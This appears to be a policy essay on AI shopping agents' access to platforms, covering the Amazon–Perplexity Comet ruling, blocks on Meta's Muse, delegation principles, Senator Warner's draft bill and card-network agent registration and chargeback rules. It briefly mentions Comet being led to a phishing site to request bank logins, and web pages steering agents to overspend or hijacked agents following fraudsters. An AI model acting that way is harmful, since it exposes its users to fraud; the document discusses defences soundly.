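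The appeals court did not decide whether that reasoning applies to AI agents, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple accessing the retailer's computers. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose what to click, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. Smith agreed that the Assistant is more than a passive tool, but held that the customer accesses Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

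Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals, because anyone who used Comet might be helping Perplexity break in. The EFF, which had filed a brief against the injunction, said the ruling was right both legally and technically.

The ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. If an agent operates a remote browser on its developer's servers, those servers contact the shop, and a court might decide that the developer has accessed the shop's site. A customer could give the same instructions to an agent with a local browser and an agent with a remote one and see no difference. The browser's location is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent should be allowed to use the shop, even if it settles the question under the statute.

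### The case in December 2026

Comet's agent can keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the lower court, which does not appear to have issued a final judgment. Smith stressed that the ruling covered only the facts before the court and did not set general rules for AI agents. The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's latest moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The hacking claim could revive if Amazon can prove facts that change the conclusion about who controlled the visits.

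Relying on contract puts more pressure on customers, because they accepted Amazon's terms. If the workshop's owner used Comet after a warning, Amazon might close the workshop's account without suing anyone, and the owner would lose access to every seller on Amazon.

### Would Amazon admit an agent that identified itself?

If a shop refuses only agents it cannot identify, an honest agent can gain access by identifying itself, but a better credential will not help if the shop refuses identified agents too. Amazon has mostly complained publicly about concealment, but its policy restricts much more than that.

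Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed could look up the price of gloves but could not log in to buy them. Kaba's letter likewise demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agent and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not use the store.

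Amazon also turns away some software that identifies itself honestly. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon's robots.txt file now barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches live web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. This is a separate restriction, because ChatGPT-User collects information and does not shop in a customer's account.

The same distinction matters for Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September, complaining that Muse did not identify itself, seemed to store customers' login details and bypassed Amazon's personalised recommendations. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits, since it showed those customers a warning, and it knew that Meta was responsible. It had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse.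 Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

Amazon therefore requires outside agents to get its agreement, and identification helps it enforce that policy. It does not appear to have named any outside agent that may buy things in customers' accounts, but it has agents of its own. Its Buy For Me service lets customers shop across brands inside Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it added an assistant called Alexa for Shopping to its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

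An outside agent could also reduce Amazon's advertising income. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that this income, worth tens of billions of dollars, might explain the dispute better than customer service does. That motive is speculative, but Amazon does decide which agents may compete with its own, much as Apple decided which payment links could compete with its commission.

### JPMorgan, X and Wikipedia

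By mid-October 2026, the bank JPMorgan Chase had also barred outside agents from customers' accounts. In *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, Daodu (2026) attributes the ban to worries about identity and liability. A bank has much more at stake than a glove seller, because one mistaken transfer could cost a customer their savings.

The identity company Proof offers a partial answer with a protocol called x401, which lets a website ask an agent for evidence of the person behind it before approving a transaction. Proof ties that evidence to a government ID and a biometric signature. This would help JPMorgan confirm that a customer had sent the agent, but it would not settle who should pay if the agent then followed a fraudster's instructions.

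Other organisations have objected to agents for reasons that identification cannot remove. Earlier in 2026, an executive at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access of the kind OpenClaw provides. In March, Wikipedia's volunteers banned TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing and editing articles. It had told them that it was an AI, but many such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes. Wikipedia's refusal is easier to defend than Amazon's because Wikipedia was protecting scarce volunteers rather than a rival agent of its own.

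### A right to send an agent

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that companies should not settle this in private. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation:** someone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent.
- **Transparency:** agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and platforms should disclose which agents they restrict and why.
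- **Proportional restriction:** a platform should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means that works.

The delegation argument is that an agent needs no right of entry beyond its user's. Similarly, when a patient cannot make medical decisions, a surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a browser, arguing that a shop should not choose its customers' browsers and so should not insist that they do their own clicking. The protection covers only what the user has instructed the agent to do, so it would not cover also collecting training data for the agent's developer.

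A critic could reply that platforms often stop people from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend gets for free something they might have bought, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer. This is true of the software but less convincing about the company that runs it, because Perplexity gains users when Comet shops well and receives screenshots of the pages.

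The main weakness is the premise that the customer is already "entitled" to use the service. Amazon can reply that its terms don't entitle the workshop's owner to shop through an agent. The analogy with surrogates is not an adequate reply, because it assumes that the owner's right does not depend on who does the clicking. Pattison and colleagues need a further argument that a platform should not have the power to impose that restriction. Their best one is that agents could help customers compare sellers and leave platforms that treat them badly, and that platforms have an interest in preventing this.

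### Authorised, but not named

Pattison and colleagues would let platforms block agents that fail to identify themselves, as Comet did, because a shop cannot honour a customer's choice of agent if it cannot tell that agent from a scraper.

They make an exception for sites that people can normally visit anonymously, where the agent would not have to name its user. It would show that someone had authorised it but would not, by default, reveal who. Like the anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose, this would let the workshop's agent check Norfield's prices without giving the workshop's name. Existing login standards and verifiable credentials could provide the technical parts.

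This exception makes little difference inside an Amazon account, where the customer has already logged in. The agent would only need to disclose also that it was an agent, which company ran it and what the customer had allowed it to do. Under Pattison and colleagues' principles, Amazon could require this information but could not use it to exclude every outside agent without a good reason.

### Testing Amazon's reasons

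A restriction is proportional only if it helps to prevent the harm, no milder measure would work as well, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Pattison and colleagues also accept credible findings from safety tests as evidence, so platforms would not have to wait for the harm to occur.

Amazon has some evidence of that kind. Kaba cited security researchers who found that Comet would visit an obvious phishing site and ask its user for bank login details. But Smith found that the evidence presented to the appeals court was limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed the problems. Amazon could reduce the danger without excluding every agent by asking customers to confirm each purchase themselves and hiding sensitive parts of the account from agents.

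Amazon's complaint that Comet shops poorly is weaker. Kaba warned that Comet might miss the best price or fail to add an item to an existing delivery. These mistakes would mostly hurt the customer, who can stop using the agent. Amazon can reasonably warn customers about them, but the risk does not justify making the choice for them.

### Server load and fraud

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. This is a real burden, especially for a small site. However, at one point in 2025, crawlers that collect training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic on Cloudflare's network as user-directed agents did, and the delegation principle does not protect those crawlers.

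A site can usually manage the load from agents by limiting how many pages they open. If a person opens 10 pages to buy gloves and an agent opens 200, the site could cap the agent at 30 or charge for the rest. Either works only if the site can tell which requests come from the agent, so platforms have a good reason to refuse agents that hide their identity, but much less reason to refuse one that identifies itself and stays within the limit.

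Fraud is a stronger objection. According to Meta, Muse asks its user to approve every transaction, but Daodu points out that this check happens inside Muse, where Amazon cannot see it. A thief who has taken over an account could send an agent that gives its company's real name. The platform can protect itself by asking the account holder directly, for example through a message to their phone.

That is probably enough for buying gloves, but even a customer's sincere approval may not be enough for a bank, because fraudsters often persuade people to approve payments. JPMorgan could let agents check a balance but refuse transfers, or allow transfers only to people the customer has paid before. Under Pattison and colleagues' test, the bank would have to explain why such limits would not work before it excluded agents completely.

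### Advertising and other people's data

Pattison and colleagues are sceptical of platforms that want to protect their advertising income. They argue that people are already allowed to use software that blocks adverts, so an agent that ignores adverts does nothing new. But a customer's freedom to block adverts does not oblige a website to serve them. A news site that depends on adverts could lose the money that pays for its articles.

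The objection is weaker for Amazon, which still makes a sale when the agent buys something. Amazon's adverts may also work against the customer by promoting a product that the agent would be right to ignore. For sites that depend on adverts, charging agents seems fairer than giving them free access or banning them. Pattison and colleagues allow restrictions that reflect real costs and expect agents to make small payments to publishers. They concede that they have no complete economic plan. The small amount of clearly independent trade on x402 also suggests that such payments will not replace adverts soon.

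A customer's permission to use an agent does not cover other people's private information. If the workshop's owner once sent a friend a present through Amazon, the friend's address may appear in a screenshot that goes to the agent's developer without the friend's consent. In a social network or email account, an agent could read thousands of messages from other people.

Pattison and colleagues accept third-party privacy as a legitimate ground for restriction but say little about how to apply it. A shop could hide old delivery addresses from agents without hindering most purchases. But an email agent could do almost nothing if it couldn't see other people's messages. The email platform might instead have to require that the agent process messages only on the user's computer, and it would struggle to check whether the agent complied.

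### Senator Warner's draft

US law gives a refused agent little help. The Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could act against a platform that promises access while secretly blocking agents. That would not help against Amazon's block on Muse, because customers can see the block. A general right to send an agent would need new legislation.

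On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The draft has no legal force. Pattison and colleagues describe their work as very close to the draft. Warner also sponsored the ACCESS Act of 2025, which aims to let people move their data between platforms and use competing services together.

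A law requiring platforms to accept users' agents would have to specify which platforms it covers. Covering every website would burden small firms such as Norfield, whose customers can easily buy elsewhere if their agents are refused. The case for a duty is stronger for a platform as large as Amazon, particularly one with its own shopping agent.

The security exception would matter just as much. If a platform only had to cite security to refuse an agent, Amazon could keep its present policy and change its stated reason. If a platform first had to prove that an agent had caused losses, a bank might have to let customers lose money before it could block the agent. Accepting credible test results as evidence would avoid that, but someone independent would have to judge the tests, because the platform and the agent's developer both have an interest in the result.

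## Card networks: Know Your Agent and who pays when it fails

A shop that sells to a customer's agent risks having the customer disown the purchase. Shops already take a similar risk with every online card payment, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have rules for who bears the loss. The bank that issued the card, called the issuer, can refund the customer and take the money back from the shop through a chargeback. Visa and Mastercard are now extending this system to agents and want them to register first.

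### One purchase, from registration to receipt

Suppose an American cyclist asks a shopping agent to buy brake pads for a particular bicycle by Friday, for no more than $60, and then goes to work. The agent finds the pads at Norfield. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay would let Norfield recognise a registered agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which AP2 says Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, would record what the cyclist allowed. A purchase that combined them would work roughly like this:

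1. **Registration.** The agent's developer registers with a card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. Visa and Mastercard each run their own, according to Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*.
2. **Permission.** The cyclist signs the limits on a screen controlled by ordinary code. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. **Offer.** Norfield signs a checkout that lists the pads and their price.
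4. **Mandates.** The agent signs a Checkout Mandate, which tells Norfield that it may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate, which tells the company holding the card details that it may pay for them.
5. **Token.** That company compares the Payment Mandate with the cyclist's limits and releases a token, which stands in for the card number.
6. **Merchant's check.** Norfield checks the agent's signature and the Checkout Mandate, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

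The agent's request to Norfield uses the Web Bot Auth signature format, with a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying and a number that works only once. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also ties each signature to one shop and one page, so a thief could not reuse it elsewhere.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to make every check. If a web page led the agent to try to buy $90 pads, both Norfield and the card company should refuse. AP2 also forbids the agent from trying to spend the same $60 allowance at a second shop unless the first has rejected the purchase, but Norfield cannot see what the agent has done elsewhere. A draft framework from EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card standards, would give shops and banks a shared record of what a customer has allowed, partly to track running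 budgets.

### What each credential proves

| Credential | Claim it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the agent's request | Key: a registered agent sent this request to this shop | The agent may be ignoring its instructions |
| Customer's signed limits | Authority: the customer allowed purchases within them | The limits may omit something important |
| Checkout and Payment Mandates | Authority: this purchase fits the limits | The shop may never deliver |
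| Card token | Authority: this agent may use this card | A thief may have taken over the customer's account |

Visa says the signature also shows that the agent has the customer's permission. But the agent makes that signature, so the shop is relying largely on Visa's vetting. A signature from the customer is better evidence. AP2 normally calls for one, though it lets a shop rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead.

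None of these credentials gives Norfield much evidence about who the customer is. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) points out that registration with a network is not portable, legally recognised proof of an agent's principal. If the principal is a shell company, Birch writes, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". This may not matter for a $60 sale, because Norfield mainly needs to know that it will keep the money.

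### The Know Your Agent framework

On 10 September 2026, Ant International (2026), which runs the Alipay+ payment network, announced with Visa and Mastercard that they had begun work on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. It has three requirements:

- **Traceability:** each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation.
- **Certification:** somebody assesses each agent against shared security and behavioural requirements.
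- **Monitoring:** the networks keep evaluating each agent, using its identity and its transactions.

Certification and monitoring go beyond the credentials in the table because they cover how an agent behaves. They could detect a registered agent that starts to misbehave, though probably only after some bad purchases.

The announcement does not name who may certify agents or set a date for finishing the framework. The companies said only that they would "explore opportunities to work towards common principles", starting with a project in Singapore that the country's financial regulator convened. Each network will keep its own process for verifying agents and approving payments. But Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, said in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register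 again with the other two. Both statements can be true if the networks share registrations but decide separately what each agent may do.

Sharing could also spread a mistake. If one network wrongly labelled an agent untrustworthy and the others relied on its label, the developer would have nowhere else to apply. Ant already uses its own Agent Trust Rating to control how much autonomy an agent gets. FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* describes the rating as proprietary, so a developer with a poor score may struggle to find out why.

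The companies did not explain what would happen to agents outside the framework. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes Mastercard's current rule for Agent Pay, "Only registered agents can transact". But an unregistered agent can still type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, as a person would. If the shop doesn't block it, the payment may well go through, and the shop has less protection if the customer disputes it.

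### Why recourse changes the decision

When the workshop considered paying Norfield £90 in advance, it stood to gain only £10, so it needed to be 90% sure that Norfield was honest. Suppose it pays by card instead and would win a refund four times in five if Norfield cheated. Its average loss from a dishonest seller falls to £18, so it needs to be only 64% sure (18/28). If it thinks Norfield is 85% likely to be honest, it can now expect to gain £5.80 instead of losing £5.

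The refund doesn't depend on Norfield still having the money, because Norfield's own bank, which processes its card payments, has to cover any chargeback Norfield cannot pay. So the bank has good reason to check Norfield before letting it take cards, and the workshop benefits from that check without making one itself.

A shop can do the same calculation for its customers. If Norfield's $60 pads cost it $40, an honest order earns $20. A fraudulent one loses the $40 and perhaps a $15 dispute fee, so Norfield should accept any agent that is more than 73% likely to be honest. A shop that makes $30 on a $1,000 phone would lose $985 to a fraudster, including the fee, so it needs to be 97% sure an agent is honest and has much more reason to refuse an unknown one.

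If the issuer bears the fraud loss, either shop could profitably accept anyone, because it keeps the money even when the card is stolen. The shop then has little reason to look for fraud. The networks therefore set conditions, such as registration and a token, before they move the loss to the issuer, which then becomes a guarantor in Coleman's sense.

### Who pays under current rules

US law limits what customers lose when a thief uses their card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives typical caps of $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. For a lost or stolen debit card, the cap is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

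Customers have weaker rights when their own agent exceeds its instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes a debit payment is authorised if the customer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent bought something the customer never wanted. The credit-card rule treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which such an agent arguably has. A credit-card customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the shop bears that loss. A business that pays by wire transfer has less protection, because even an unauthorised payment generally binds it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

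Visa's rules now address agents directly. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which fights chargebacks for merchants, says the 24 October 2026 edition makes cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. The provider must get the cardholder's consent, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. But Visa did not create a separate procedure for disputes about agents, so it is unclear how much weight an issuer will give the new rule when a customer complains.

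| What happened | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| Fraud through a registered agent with an authenticated token | The issuer |
| Fraud by an agent that typed in a card number | The shop, unless the cardholder completed the bank's extra security check |
| The customer's agent bought the wrong thing | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched the customer's instructions and the listing |

Agents often cannot complete the bank's extra check, because it expects a person with a known device.

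Card rules also assume that either the customer makes a purchase or a merchant charges a customer it already knows, as with a subscription. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* notes that an agent buying days later from a shop it chose itself fits neither category.

### What a signed instruction can settle

If the cyclist approved a checkout that listed the wrong pads, the signed approval is good evidence for Norfield. If the agent bought $80 pads against a $60 limit, Norfield should have caught the error, because AP2 requires the merchant to compare the order with the limits. Responsibility is less clear if the agent buys $50 pads that don't fit. The cyclist said which bicycle they were for, but the signed limits might cover only the price and the type of product.

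Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but with only a one-hour connection to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could reasonably say that a usable ticket was an implied condition. An earlier version of AP2 let the merchant bring the customer back to resolve this kind of uncertainty. For example, a seller with three kinds of concert seat that met the instructions could ask the customer to pick one. This takes a little time, but it prevents some disputes and needs no further proof of the agent's identity.

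No card rule makes the agent's developer pay for the agent's mistakes. A customer can sue the developer for breach of contract, and a large merchant can negotiate for the developer to cover losses, but Goodwin expects smaller merchants to have less bargaining power. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. Users are asked to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI does not fund refunds or chargebacks under its terms unless the law requires it to.

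American Express promised more in April 2026, when it said it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent had sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. It has not said whether it or the merchant would absorb the cost.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract their agent makes, only those that meet set limits such as a maximum price, or none. The proposal does not specify who pays for a chargeback, and it is not yet law.

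### How many agents are buying?

In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Luke Gebb of American Express as saying there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as transactions. Use has grown since. Birch reports that in July Visa announced live agent purchases across Europe with more than 30 issuers and merchants. Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. Neither company's figures show how many purchases registered agents have made on the card networks.

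Visa has cited the widely repeated but misleading figure that AI-driven visits to US shopping sites grew 4,700% in a year. Loosemore points out that the visits started from a tiny base and that most came from people using AI for research, not from agents buying things.

Chargeflow found no public dispute rate for agents' orders. To judge whether registration is worth requiring, a shop would need to compare dispute rates for registered agents, unregistered agents and ordinary customers buying similar goods. Without those figures, it cannot tell how much registration should raise its confidence that an agent is honest.

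A shop might turn agents away even if somebody else repaid every loss, because the disputes would still count against it. Visa's usual limit is 1.5% for the ratio of a merchant's fraud reports and disputes to its sales, and it applies once the merchant has at least 1,500 such reports and disputes a month. In an invented example from Chargeflow, 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders lead to disputes. If agents place a fifth of the orders, the shop's overall dispute rate is 1.68%, which is above Visa's 1.5%.

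### Two networks and many small developers

Card networks can spread a new rule quickly because they already have contracts with the banks that serve merchants and customers. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) says that merchants can use Agent Pay without writing new code. A company such as Cloudflare checks the agent's signature, and the agent enters its token in the ordinary card form. Visa can also disqualify an agent provider, much as browser makers can drop a certificate authority. A new identity registry would have to build all of this from scratch.

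But merchants pay fees on card sales and have fought the networks over them for years. Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update April 17* (2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had settled the last claims from a group of about five dozen merchants in one antitrust case. If registered agents can pay only by card, shops that want business from those agents will be less able to steer customers towards cheaper ways to pay.

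The power is also concentrated in Visa, Mastercard and Ant, which have combined annual revenue of more than $77 billion, according to The Stack's *Visa, Mastercard, Ant Group band together for agentic commerce framework*. Registration may soon matter before anyone pays. Lohe and Allen said Cloudflare would offer shops a setting that lets agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass their other bot protections. A price-comparison agent that never buys anything might then need a card network's approval to read the prices.

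It is unclear how easily a small developer can register or what it costs. Visa (2026) launched a single connection for companies that build agents, sell to them or process their payments, but in April it was still a pilot with selected partners, including Amazon's cloud business. An open-source agent that thousands of people run on their own laptops has no single operator who could register it.

The Know Your Agent announcement leaves some room for such agents, because it would accept a link to a validated cardholder in place of an operator. The cyclist's bank already knows who the cyclist is, so it could vouch that the cyclist had authorised a particular agent's key to spend up to $60, whoever wrote the software. The agent still wouldn't meet the certification requirement, since nobody would have tested it. But the networks could reasonably waive the test for agents with such a low cap.

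### Actions that no chargeback can undo

In an August 2026 briefing for Public Digital, Loosemore applies the phrase "Know Your Agent" to more than payments. Loosemore advises public services and established businesses to check three things about every request with serious consequences: who sent it, whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and whether the action is within the organisation's own limits.

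Loosemore advises that when an unsigned request arrives in a customer's logged-in session, the login should be treated as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not that a human is operating the session. The organisation's own limits still apply to the request, as they do to requests from a hijacked agent with a valid signature and genuine permission.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed permissions can work, but doubts the same approach will suit benefits, health or housing. Some of the pressure on public services comes from genuine requests. One Dutch municipality saw objections to property-tax valuations rise by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Checking who sent each objection would not have reduced the number much, because the residents were entitled to object.

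A mistaken purchase is usually refunded. But if an agent wrongly withdraws a housing application, the applicant could lose a place in the queue that no payment would restore. The housing office could hold every withdrawal for a week and write to the applicant before acting on it. That would protect the applicant whether the request came from a registered agent, an unregistered one or a thief with the password.
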